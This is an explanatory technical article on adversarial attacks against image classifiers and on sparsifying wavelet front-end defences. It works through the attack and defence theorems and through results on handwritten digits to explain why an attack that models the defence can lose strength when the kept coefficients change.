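# Why a white-box attack can lose strength against a defence that changes the subspace the classifier sees

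## What do the attacker, the classifier and the input transformation each do?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the familiar cases the input is a picture, and the altered version looks the same to a person, but the classifier (the program that sorts pictures into categories) puts it in the wrong category. Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and later attacks have broken most of them.

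Some defences use a transformation, called a front end, to change the picture before the classifier receives it. The front end removes most of the picture's fine detail, with the aim of removing the attacker's changes too. It is hard to measure how much protection this gives, because the only practical test is to attack the defended classifier, and a poorly designed attack makes any defence look good.

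### The sign attack on a linear classifier

A picture with N pixels is a list x of N brightness values. A linear classifier holds a list w of N weights, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The total is the score, w·x = Σ w_i x_i. A positive score might mean "7" and a negative one "3". (Most linear classifiers also add a constant, which the attacker cannot touch and which makes no difference here.)

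The attacker adds a perturbation e to the picture. Without a limit on e, the attacker could swap in a different picture. The limit is usually set on the ℓ∞ norm of e, which means that no pixel may change by more than a perturbation budget ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them as a well-defined exercise, since a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. The value of ε must be read together with the pixel scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 is about 8 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and if it runs from −1 to 1, the same change in brightness is 0.062.

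Adding e moves the score by w·e = Σ w_i e_i. Each term in that sum can be at most ε|w_i|, and the attacker reaches this maximum by raising the pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. The choice at one pixel does not restrict the choice at any other, so the best perturbation overall is

e = ε sign(w), which moves the score by ε Σ|w_i|.

If the image has three pixels, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.35. To lower the score, the attacker adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

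The sum Σ|w_i| has one term per pixel. If the picture has N pixels and the weights have average size m, the attack moves the score by εmN, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel, ε, stays fixed. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have size m and a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel's change, the typical shift is εm√N. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, N is 784 and √N is 28, so the sign attack is about 28 times as strong as the noise.

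In practice this is enough to ruin a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original pictures to 99% after a sign attack with ε = 0.25. That is a large change to each pixel, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people still read the altered digits easily. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ran the same task in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) with a linear support vector machine, which chooses the weights differently. Accuracy fell from 98.20% to 0%, also at ε = 0.25, but their pixel scale ran from −1 to 1, twice as wide a range, so the change was half as large relative to that range.

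### Gradient attacks on a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights for the attacker to copy signs from. The gradient takes its place. Training a network requires a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right category a low probability, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once, at the original picture, and changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign:

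e = ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

On a two-class linear classifier this is exactly the sign attack. On a deep network it relies on the gradient at the starting point staying a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. There is some reason to expect that it will. Many networks consist largely of pieces that are linear until a switch flips, and *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that a small perturbation flips few switches, so that close to any given picture the network behaves like a linear classifier with weights specific to that picture. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

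Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. One step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already altered picture.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip any pixel that now lies more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. A single run can get stuck because it climbs to whichever peak of the loss is nearest. Attackers therefore use random restarts, running PGD again from many random points within the budget, and the attack succeeds on a picture if any one run does. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes restarts as allowing a wider exploration of the input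 space. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of five pictures and found peaks that were far apart but similar in height, with no outliers of much higher loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from networks without a front end, and adding one can change the loss landscape a good deal.

A table from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. Their four-layer network classified all ten MNIST digits with 99.31% accuracy. With no defence and an attack budget of 0.2 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), FGSM reduced accuracy to 42.01%. A thousand small gradient-sign steps, starting from the original picture, reduced it to 6.34%, and PGD with 100 random restarts reduced it to 5.12%.

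### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

All of those figures describe one network at one budget. Accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the percentage of pictures for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. A user of the classifier would rather know the percentage for which no adversarial example exists within the budget.

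A network's true robustness can never be higher than its measured accuracy under attack. A successful attack produces an actual picture that the classifier gets wrong. When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because the attacker has tried only hundreds or thousands of points in a space with one dimension per pixel. The 42% accuracy above overstated the network's robustness because FGSM was a poor attack on it.

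Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true and measured vulnerability its obscurity to the attack. This gap can be very large. One defence for photographs, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, kept 75% accuracy in a repeat of its original evaluation but 0% against their stronger attack. Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 published models and got lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that high accuracy under attack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the two still cannot be distinguished using the standard benchmark.

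### Bases, coefficients and projection

The front ends discussed here keep a few numbers that describe the picture and discard the rest. To illustrate, we can plot a picture with only two pixels, of brightness 0.8 and 0.7, as a point on a plane, with the first pixel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. We can then draw two new axes at 45 degrees to these, one in the direction (1, 1)/√2, along which both pixels brighten together, and one in the direction (1, −1)/√2, along which one pixel brightens as the other darkens. These two vectors each have length 1 and meet at a right angle, so they form an orthonormal basis.

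The picture's coefficients are its coordinates on the new axes. Each is the dot product of the picture with that axis's basis vector, which gives 1.5/√2 (about 1.06) on the first axis and 0.1/√2 (about 0.07) on the second. The point itself has not changed, so multiplying each basis vector by its coefficient and adding the results gives back 0.8 and 0.7 exactly. Because the two pixels are almost equal, the first coefficient holds nearly all of the picture.

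Setting the small coefficient to zero moves the point to (0.75, 0.75), the closest point on the first axis. This is a projection onto a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace of the sheet. The same projection applies to anything the attacker adds to the point. It keeps all of a perturbation of (0.1, 0.1), which lies along the line, but removes one of (0.1, −0.1), which is at right angles to the line, even though both use the same amount of the attacker's budget.

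A picture x with N pixels can be written in terms of N basis vectors ψ₁, …, ψ_N, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Its coefficients are the dot products ψ_k·x. Any set S of K basis vectors spans a K-dimensional subspace. Projecting a vector v onto this subspace keeps only the part of v that lies in it, which is the sum of (ψ_k·v)ψ_k over the vectors ψ_k in S.

Wavelets extend the two-pixel trick to a whole picture. Each wavelet roughly compares neighbouring patches at one place and one size, from adjacent pixels up to large areas. The result, called a coefficient, is near zero where the picture is flat and large only where brightness changes, as at the edge of a pen stroke. Most of a typical picture has no edges, so a few large coefficients carry most of the content. A top-K front end keeps the K largest coefficients, ignoring sign, sets the others to zero and rebuilds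 the picture from what is left. It chooses which K to keep separately for each picture. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues got the best results when K was between 1% and 5% of N. At 3.5%, their four-layer network, retrained on pictures rebuilt this way, still classified 98.97% of unattacked digits correctly.

### What the attacker knows

The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats the attacker's knowledge of the target as one of the basic features of an attack. A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's weights and can at most submit pictures and read the answers. A white-box attacker has the weights and a full description of any defence. The work on top-K front ends adds a level in between, the semi-white-box attacker, who has the weights but ignores the front end. Against a linear classifier, this attacker uses ε sign(w), as if there were no defence.

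A claim that a defence is secure has to hold against the white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A designer may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key or a fresh random number for each input, but cannot reasonably count on the method staying hidden, and a defence that depends on attackers not knowing the method fails once they learn it. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but success against a black-box attacker is little evidence of security against a better-informed one.

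A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a semi-white-box one, because the attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and use ε sign(w). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) accordingly treats it as a warning sign when black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The results follow the expected order when the front end keeps few coefficients. For the 3-versus-7 task with 2% of coefficients kept and ε = 0.1, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured 98.37% accuracy under the semi-white-box attack and 95.37% under the white-box attack.

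Marzi and colleagues found that when the front end kept a larger share of the coefficients, the white-box attack became less damaging than the semi-white-box one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues saw the same reversal when they raised the budget. In their four-layer network at ε = 0.2, a one-step attack also did less damage when it used an accurate description of the front end. Accuracy fell to 82.02% when the attack's gradient treated the front end as leaving the picture unchanged, but only to 86.08% when the gradient included the front end's projection.

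## How does keeping only the largest coefficients weaken an attack?

The top-K front end gives the most protection when the attacker's changes are too small to alter which coefficients it keeps. The theory behind the defence covers this case, where extra knowledge can only help the attacker. The reversal described above must therefore come from cases where the theory's assumptions do not hold.

### What the front end keeps and what it removes

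A picture's support is the set of K coefficients that the front end keeps for it. Marzi et al. and Gopalakrishnan et al. both retrain the classifier on pictures rebuilt from their supports, to adapt it to the missing detail.

For a 28-by-28 digit with K at 2% of N, the front end rebuilds 784 pixels from about 16 coefficients, yet most of the picture's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) survives. An orthonormal basis preserves energy, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixels, and a few large coefficients can account for nearly all of it. The two-pixel picture in the previous section has energy 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13, and its larger coefficient accounts for 1.125 of that, or 99.6%. The classifier's accuracy is evidence that digits also lose little of value. Marzi and colleagues' support vector machine (SVM) scored 98.20% on ordinary unattacked pictures and 98.59%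 after retraining on pictures rebuilt from 2% of their coefficients.

A sign attack changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, so its energy over N pixels is ε²N. If the signs follow no particular pattern, each of the N coefficients receives ε² on average, and the K that survive carry only K/N of the energy. The front end therefore removes about 98% of the attack's energy at a setting where it removes little of the picture's.

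The theory assumes that the picture has at most K nonzero coefficients, so the front end returns it unchanged when there is no attack. Real pictures meet this assumption only approximately, which is why K cannot be too small.

### The change in score under each attack

Suppose the attacker adds e and the support stays the same, which Marzi and colleagues call the high signal-to-noise regime. Each coefficient in the support changes from ψ_k·x to ψ_k·x + ψ_k·e, and the front end deletes everything else. Writing P for the projection onto the subspace that the support spans, the classifier receives x + Pe, and its score moves by

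w·Pe = Σ (ψ_k·w)(ψ_k·e), summed over the K coefficients in the support.

Swapping w and e leaves this sum unchanged, so w·Pe = e·Pw. The front end therefore has the same effect on the score as leaving the perturbation alone and replacing the classifier's weights w with Pw. An attacker who knows this can use the same method as before, copying signs from Pw instead of w.

With ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, the results are:

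| Situation | Perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | ε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| Front end, semi-white-box attack | ε sign(w) | ε\|sign(w)·Pw\| |
| Front end, one-shot projected attack | ε sign(Pw) | ε‖Pw‖₁ |

The white-box attack in these papers is the one-shot projected attack. The attacker finds the support from the clean picture and builds P from it. As long as the support stays fixed, no perturbation within the budget moves the score further than this attack does, so the semi-white-box attack can at best equal it.

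### A four-pixel example

For a picture of four pixels in a row, the Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, consists of

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2.

The constant vector gives the overall brightness, the next compares the left half with the right, and the last two compare neighbouring pixels. A uniform grey picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a nonzero coefficient only for the constant vector, so a front end with K = 1 keeps that vector. In this example, the classifier's weights are w = (3, −1, 1, −1) and the budget is 0.1.

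Without the front end, the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the score rises by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. With the front end, the same perturbation does not change the score. Its entries average to zero, so it has no component along the constant vector, and the front end removes all of it.

The projected weights are Pw = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because projecting onto the constant vector replaces every entry with the average. All four signs are positive, so the one-shot projected attack adds 0.1 to every pixel. The front end leaves this change intact, and the score rises by 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. The attacker recovers a third of the original effect by brightening the whole picture instead of changing the pixel-to-pixel differences, where the classifier is most sensitive. In both attacks the constant coefficient remains by far the largest, so the assumption of a fixed support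 holds.

If the picture had led the front end to keep a different vector, the semi-white-box attack would have changed the score by 0 for the left-right comparison, 0.4 for the comparison of the first two pixels or 0.2 for the comparison of the last two. Together with the 0 for the constant vector, these changes add up to 0.6, the undefended effect. The total always equals the undefended effect, because in any orthonormal basis the products (ψ_k·sign(w))(ψ_k·w) over all N vectors sum to sign(w)·w, which is ‖w‖₁. A front end that keeps K of the N vectors keeps K of the N terms, and if its choice is unrelated to w, it keeps K/N of the total on average.

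The "on average" is needed because a projection can also make an attack stronger. For example, if w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the front end keeps the constant vector and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, the undefended change in score is 0.1. The projected weights are (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), whose absolute values add up to 1.5, so the one-shot projected attack changes the score by 0.15. Its perturbation is within the budget at every pixel when it enters the front end, but changes the first pixel by 0.15 when it leaves. A top-K front end therefore does not weaken every attack on every linear classifier, and a general result has to be about typical weights.

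### Theorem 1: the attacker ignores the front end

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues make "typical" precise by drawing the N weights independently from one distribution with mean and median zero, average absolute value μ and average square σ². They hold the picture and its support fixed. Without a front end, the change in score is close to εμN for large N, by the law of large numbers. They prove in Theorem 1 that, as K and N grow, the change in score from the semi-white-box attack, divided by K, converges in probability to εμ. The front end thus reduces the attack's effect to about K/N of its original size, or about 2% when it keeps 2% of the coefficients.

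Each vector in the support contributes the product of ψ_k·w and ψ_k·sign(w). Expanding this product gives one term for each pair of pixels. For two different pixels, the term averages to zero because the weights are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. For a pixel paired with itself, the term averages to μ times the square of that pixel's entry in ψ_k. These squares add up to 1, so each vector contributes μ on average and K vectors contribute Kμ.

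We still need to show that the sum stays close to its expected value. The contributions from different vectors are slightly negatively correlated, so the variance of the sum is at most K(σ² + μ²). Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a large deviation in terms of the variance. Here it implies that the average contribution per vector differs from μ by more than δ with probability at most (σ² + μ²)/(Kδ²), which goes to zero as K grows.

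It does so slowly, and with normally distributed weights and K = 16, the bound still allows a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. For images the size of an MNIST digit, K/N is a reasonable guide to the average over many random classifiers, but a rough one for any single classifier.

### Theorem 2: the attacker uses the front end

An attacker who copies signs from Pw does better than this, and how much better depends on the shape of the basis vectors. The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the bound

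ε‖Pw‖₁ ≤ ε Σ |ψ_k·w| ‖ψ_k‖₁, summed over the support,

which follows from adding up the absolute values of the K pieces of Pw separately. It is exact when no two of the basis vectors share a pixel. Gopalakrishnan (2020), in *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning*, reports that this is approximately true for MNIST when the front end keeps 1% to 5% of the coefficients.

The factor ‖ψ_k‖₁ measures how widely a basis vector spreads across pixels. The squared entries of each basis vector add up to 1, so a vector with one nonzero entry has ‖ψ_k‖₁ = 1, while one spread evenly over s pixels has entries of size 1/√s and ‖ψ_k‖₁ = √s. The attacker can change each pixel by ε regardless of how many others change, so many small changes can add up in the coefficient of a widely spread vector, as they do in the score of an undefended classifier.

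Theorem 2 keeps the random weights and adds three conditions:

- ‖ψ_k‖₁ grows no faster than log N for the vectors in the support.
- The largest entry of each of these vectors shrinks to zero as N grows.
- The weights stay below some fixed bound.

Then, with probability approaching 1 as N grows, the one-shot projected attack changes the score by at most the order of K·polylog(N), where polylog(N) means some fixed power of log N. This is at most of order K·polylog(N)/N times the change without the defence. Marzi and colleagues prove this with the central limit theorem. Since no single pixel dominates ψ_k·w, it behaves like a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, so it is very rarely larger than a power of log N. The condition on ‖ψ_k‖₁ limits the other factor in each term, and the sum has K terms.

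Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* that a small K is not enough and that the basis vectors must also be localised. There and in later papers, they prefer wavelets to the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG compression. Many wavelets cover a small patch, while the transform's vectors are waves running across the whole area they describe. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) pursue a related idea with a projection learned from data. They investigate sparse principal component analysis instead of the standard form, which finds the directions along which training pictures vary most. In the sparse version, each direction involves fewer pixels.

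Some wavelets do not meet the theorem's conditions. In the two-dimensional Haar basis, the finest wavelets cover four pixels and have entries of ±1/2 however large the picture is, so their largest entry does not shrink. The coarsest ones span the whole picture and have ‖ψ_k‖₁ = √N, which grows much faster than log N. The fine wavelets are only a technical problem, because for bounded, independent weights Hoeffding's inequality gives the same control over ψ_k·w without the central limit theorem. The coarse wavelets leave a real gap in the argument, since the largest coefficients of a picture are often coarse ones.

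The theorem also gives no figure for a picture of a particular size. For N = 784, log N is about 6.7, so K·log N/N is about 14% at K = 16. Replacing log N with (log N)² raises this to about 91%, which would be hardly any protection.

If the weights are normally distributed, a direct calculation is more informative. Let p_i be the sum of the squared entries at pixel i over the K vectors in the support. Entry i of Pw is then normally distributed with standard deviation σ√p_i, and the one-shot projected attack retains on average a share

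(1/N) Σ √p_i

of the undefended effect. The p_i always add up to K, so the share is largest when they are all equal, and it can never exceed √(K/N). With 16 vectors spread evenly over all 784 pixels, the attacker keeps 1/7 of the effect, or 14%. With 16 vectors that each cover their own block of 16 pixels evenly, the attacker keeps 8%. With 16 single-pixel vectors, the figure falls to 2%, the same as for the semi-white-box attack.

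Localisation helps, but it is not decisive for pictures this small. Even the worst orthonormal basis reduces the attack about sevenfold, provided the weights are random. The advantage of localised vectors grows with the number of pixels if K stays the same.

### Trained weights are not random

A classifier trained on pictures of digits does not learn independent weights. Pixels at the edges of an MNIST picture are black in almost every example, so the classifier learns almost nothing about them, and neighbouring pixels inside the digit tend to be bright or dark together.

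A bigger problem for the theorems is that they assume w is unrelated to the subspace that the front end keeps. The weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of its training pictures, and after retraining, the front end has already rebuilt those pictures. A wavelet that it discards from every training picture gets no weight, and wavelets that it keeps often are likely to get more than their share. The projection therefore probably keeps more of w than it would if the weights were random. In the extreme case, Pw equals w and the projection gives no protection. This happens in the four-pixel example with w = (1, 1, 1, 1), where the attacker moves the score by 0.4 with or without the front end.

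There is also evidence that the number of pixels does not determine how vulnerable a linear classifier is. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that many small changes adding up is not a sufficient explanation for adversarial examples, and describes classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to them. In its experiments with SVMs, the strength of adversarial examples depended on regularisation, a training penalty that discourages fitting the training pictures too closely. With very little regularisation, the classifier overfitted and strong adversarial examples appeared. An SVM's vulnerability can therefore change a great deal while N stays the same, which the random model leaves out. This does not refute the K/N result, which compares the same weights with and without a projection, but it means retraining on simplified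 pictures could itself make a classifier more or less robust.

For a particular SVM, anyone with the weights can compute ‖Pw‖₁/‖w‖₁ for each test picture, without a probability model, and see how much of the attack the projection removes. The published tables instead give accuracies, which depend on both this ratio and how far each picture's score is from zero before the attack.

### Results on handwritten digits

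Both groups of experiments use a linear SVM trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker knows the correct answer for each test picture and pushes the score away from it. Marzi and colleagues point out that this setting is slightly pessimistic, because a real attacker would usually see only the classifier's own answer. In all the front-end results below, the front end keeps the largest 2% of coefficients.

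| | Marzi and colleagues | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Budget ε | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Wavelet | Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 | Daubechies-5 |
| No front end, no attack | 98.20% | 98.64% |
| No front end, sign attack | 0% | 0.25% |
| Front end, semi-white-box attack | 97.31% | 98.37% |
| Front end, one-shot projected attack | 94.62% | 95.37% |

The budgets are closer than they look, because Marzi and colleagues' 0.25 becomes 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The workshop paper *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* restates the budget as 0.12 and gives the same front-end accuracies. The later experiment used a smaller budget as well as a different wavelet, so its higher accuracies are no evidence that the wavelet is better. The Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau wavelets are also not quite orthonormal, so the later experiment matches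 the theory more closely.

In both experiments, attacks that made the undefended SVM misclassify almost every picture left the defended one right on about 95% or more. The attacker still gains from knowing the front end. In Marzi and colleagues' experiment, the one-shot projected attack doubled the error rate from 2.69% to 5.38%, and in the later one it nearly tripled it, from 1.63% to 4.63%. The formulas imply this ordering when the support stays fixed.

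It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the projection, because the defended SVM has different weights as well as a front end. The accuracies are also upper bounds in the sense explained earlier. The one-shot projected attack is the strongest possible only for pictures whose support does not change.

Marzi and colleagues found similar results for other pairs of digits. The front end damages the digits if K is too small and lets too much of the attack through if K is too large. Even with the best K, it does not change the part of the perturbation that lies in the subspace it keeps. The research group later tried to deal with this part too. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) describes a front end that keeps only the largest coefficients and then rounds each to plus or minus a fixed value. A small change to a coefficient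 therefore disappears unless it flips the sign or alters which coefficients the front end selects.

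## When does an attack that knows the defence aim at the wrong subspace?

In the one-shot projected attack, the attacker computes the support from the clean picture, but the front end selects the K largest coefficients of the altered picture. If the alteration changes which coefficients are largest, the attacker has tuned the perturbation to a subspace that the classifier no longer sees.

The semi-white-box attack has a different fault, which appears even when the support stays the same. The attacker takes the sign for each pixel from w, although the front end has in effect replaced w with Pw. Wherever the two signs disagree, the attacker pushes that pixel the wrong way. If w has no zero entries, the change in score is the absolute value of

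ε‖Pw‖₁ − 2ε Σ |(Pw)_i|, summed over the pixels where w and Pw have opposite signs.

The first term is the effect of the one-shot projected attack with a fixed support. In the four-pixel example, w was (3, −1, 1, −1) and Pw was (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Their signs disagree at two pixels, so the semi-white-box attacker loses 2 × 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2, which is all of that effect.

This fault can only cost the attacker something. A change of support can go either way.

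### An example with three pixels

Suppose each basis vector is a single pixel. The coefficients are then the pixel values, and a front end with K = 2 keeps the two largest. The picture is x = (1, 0.5, 0.45), the weights are w = (1, 1, 3) and the attacker's budget is 0.1. The front end keeps pixels 1 and 2, so the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The attacker wants to lower the score.

The clean support gives Pw = (1, 1, 0). The one-shot attacker darkens the first two pixels by 0.1 each, leaves the third alone because the front end deletes it, and expects the score to fall from 1.5 to 1.3. But in the altered picture, (0.9, 0.4, 0.45), pixel 3 is brighter than pixel 2, so the front end keeps pixel 3 instead. The score rises by half, to 0.9 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.25.

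The semi-white-box attacker darkens all three pixels. Pixel 3 stays behind pixel 2, the support does not change, and the score is 1.3. No perturbation within the budget can lower it further.

If the third weight is −3 instead of 3, the clean score is still 1.5. The one-shot attacker makes the same perturbation as before, because Pw does not contain the third weight. This time the swap helps the attacker, and the score falls to 0.9 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.45. The semi-white-box attacker brightens pixel 3 and lowers the score further.

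| Weights | Attack | Altered picture | Pixels kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | One-shot projected | (0.9, 0.4, 0.45) | 1 and 3 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1, 3) | Semi-white-box | (0.9, 0.4, 0.35) | 1 and 2 | 1.3 |
| (1, 1, −3) | One-shot projected | (0.9, 0.4, 0.45) | 1 and 3 | −0.45 |
| (1, 1, −3) | Semi-white-box | (0.9, 0.4, 0.55) | 1 and 3 | −0.75 |

With the original weights, the one-shot attack works as long as the budget is below 0.05, because pixel 2 still ranks above pixel 3. The score falls towards 1.4 as the budget approaches 0.05, then jumps to about 2.3 just above it. The larger budget makes this attack worse because its formula always uses the whole budget.

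### When the support cannot change

Proposition 1, which appears in both Marzi and colleagues and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, gives a condition under which no such swap can happen. Let λ be the size of the smallest coefficient in the support, and let M be the largest value of ‖ψ_k‖₁ for any vector in the basis. If the picture has exactly K nonzero coefficients and

λ > 2εM,

then every perturbation within the budget leaves the support unchanged. The papers call λ/ε the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is why they describe a fixed support as the high-SNR regime.

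The proof takes four steps:

1. The perturbation changes coefficient k by ψ_k·e. No entry of e is larger than ε, so this change is at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁, and therefore at most εM.
2. Each kept coefficient had a size of at least λ, so its size is still at least λ − εM.
3. Each dropped coefficient was zero, so its size is now at most εM.
4. If λ > 2εM, then λ − εM > εM, and every kept coefficient is still larger than every dropped one.

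The third step requires exact sparsity. Marzi and colleagues' proof replaces |ψ_j·(x + e)| with |ψ_j·e| for the dropped coefficients, which is valid only if ψ_j·x = 0. In the three-pixel picture, λ is 0.5 and M is 1, so 2εM is 0.2 and the inequality holds easily. The support still changes because the dropped pixel started at 0.45, not zero.

A version for real pictures needs one more quantity. If ν is the size of the largest dropped coefficient, the bound in step 3 becomes ν + εM, and the same argument gives the condition

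λ − ν > 2εM.

The left-hand side is the support gap. It is 0.05 in the three-pixel picture, well short of the required 0.2. (Robustness proofs for related sparse models use a similar margin called the encoder gap.)

Both versions are easier to satisfy when the basis vectors are localised, because M is then smaller. This favours wavelets over the discrete cosine transform, as Marzi and colleagues point out, but for a different reason from the one in Theorem 2.

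The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because M comes from the most spread-out vector in the basis, even if that vector's coefficient is not close to the cut-off. For example, a digit made of 100 white pixels with value 1 on a black background of 0 has energy 100, so the smallest of 16 kept coefficients is at most √(100/16) = 2.5. At ε = 0.1, Proposition 1 requires M to be below 12.5. A vector spread evenly over a 28-by-28 picture has ‖ψ_k‖₁ = 28, so if the basis contains one, no digit of this kind meets the condition.

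A sharper test compares coefficients in pairs. Writing c_k for ψ_k·x, a kept coefficient i and a dropped coefficient j cannot change places if

|c_i| − |c_j| > ε(‖ψ_i‖₁ + ‖ψ_j‖₁).

If this holds for every such pair, the support is safe, and a coarse wavelet with a very large coefficient no longer spoils the result for all the others.

### The two parts of the change in score

Let S be the support of the clean picture, S′ the support of the altered one, and P and P′ the projections onto the subspaces they span. The classifier's score is w·Px before the attack and w·P′(x + e) after it. The difference is

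w·P′e + w·(P′ − P)x.

The first term is the perturbation carried by the coefficients the front end now keeps. The second term accounts for the change in which coefficients of the original image are kept. It adds c_k(ψ_k·w) for each coefficient that enters the support and subtracts the same product for each one that leaves.

The one-shot attacker optimises w·Pe, which uses the old projection instead of the new one and omits the second term. In the three-pixel example with w = (1, 1, 3), the first term is −0.1 because the attacker darkened pixel 1 and did not change pixel 3. The second term is 3 × 0.45 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Together they raise the score by 0.75, from 1.5 to 2.25.

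The second term does not shrink in proportion to the budget. When two coefficients change places, both have size t, and the score jumps by t times the difference between their signed weights. A tiny perturbation can cause this jump if the support gap is tiny. The second term is constant between jumps, so the gradient of the score contains no information about it.

This is why Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in their workshop paper, describe the one-shot perturbation as optimal only "assuming high SNR". In their longer paper, they split the change in a deep network's output in the same way, with the network's internal switches in place of the support. One term is the perturbation multiplied by the network's new local weights, and the other comes from the switches that flip. They note that an attacker may sometimes do better by using the whole budget in one step, to flip many switches and enlarge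 the second term. The same could be true of a top-K front end, where a large step might cause a useful swap in the support that small steps would never cause.

### Why ignoring the front end can work better

Although the semi-white-box attacker has less information, it handles swaps better because it pushes on every coefficient, including those outside the support.

An attacker who wants to lower the score can add the perturbation −ε sign(w), which changes coefficient k by −ε ψ_k·sign(w). For random, normally distributed weights, ψ_k·sign(w) has a correlation of about 0.8 with ψ_k·w, the classifier's weight on that coefficient. The attack therefore tends to shrink coefficients that raise the score and enlarge those that lower it. This applies to dropped coefficients as much as to kept ones, so the coefficients that enter the support tend to help the attacker.

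The one-shot attacker has no such influence over which coefficients enter the support to replace those that drop out. With normally distributed weights, the part of w inside the clean support's subspace is independent of the part outside it. The attacker uses only the inside part, so the entering coefficients have weights unrelated to the perturbation and on average contribute nothing to the change in score. The perturbation also shrinks some coefficients that raised the score, and the attacker still gains when these drop out.

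A one-shot attack probably does worse against trained weights than against random ones. Training makes most coefficients count towards the right answer, so a newly admitted part of the original picture will often help the classifier, as pixel 3 did with its weight of 3.

An experiment by Bakiskan and colleagues is relevant here, although their front end differs from the one in the theory. It divides a colour photograph into small patches, describes each patch with a dictionary of 500 patterns, and keeps the T largest coefficients per patch. It then rounds the kept coefficients, so an attack works mainly by changing which coefficients are nonzero. They ran two attacks. The first passed the gradient through only the T kept coefficients. The second passed it through the largest 2T, so it also took account of coefficients just below the cut-off. Both attacks used 40 steps, 10 random restarts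 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Coefficients kept per patch (T) | Gradient through T | Gradient through 2T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.79% | 48.26% |
| 2 | 47.89% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 47.11% | 42.21% |
| 10 | 48.48% | 44.83% |
| 15 | 46.89% | 44.55% |
| 20 | 40.96% | 45.27% |

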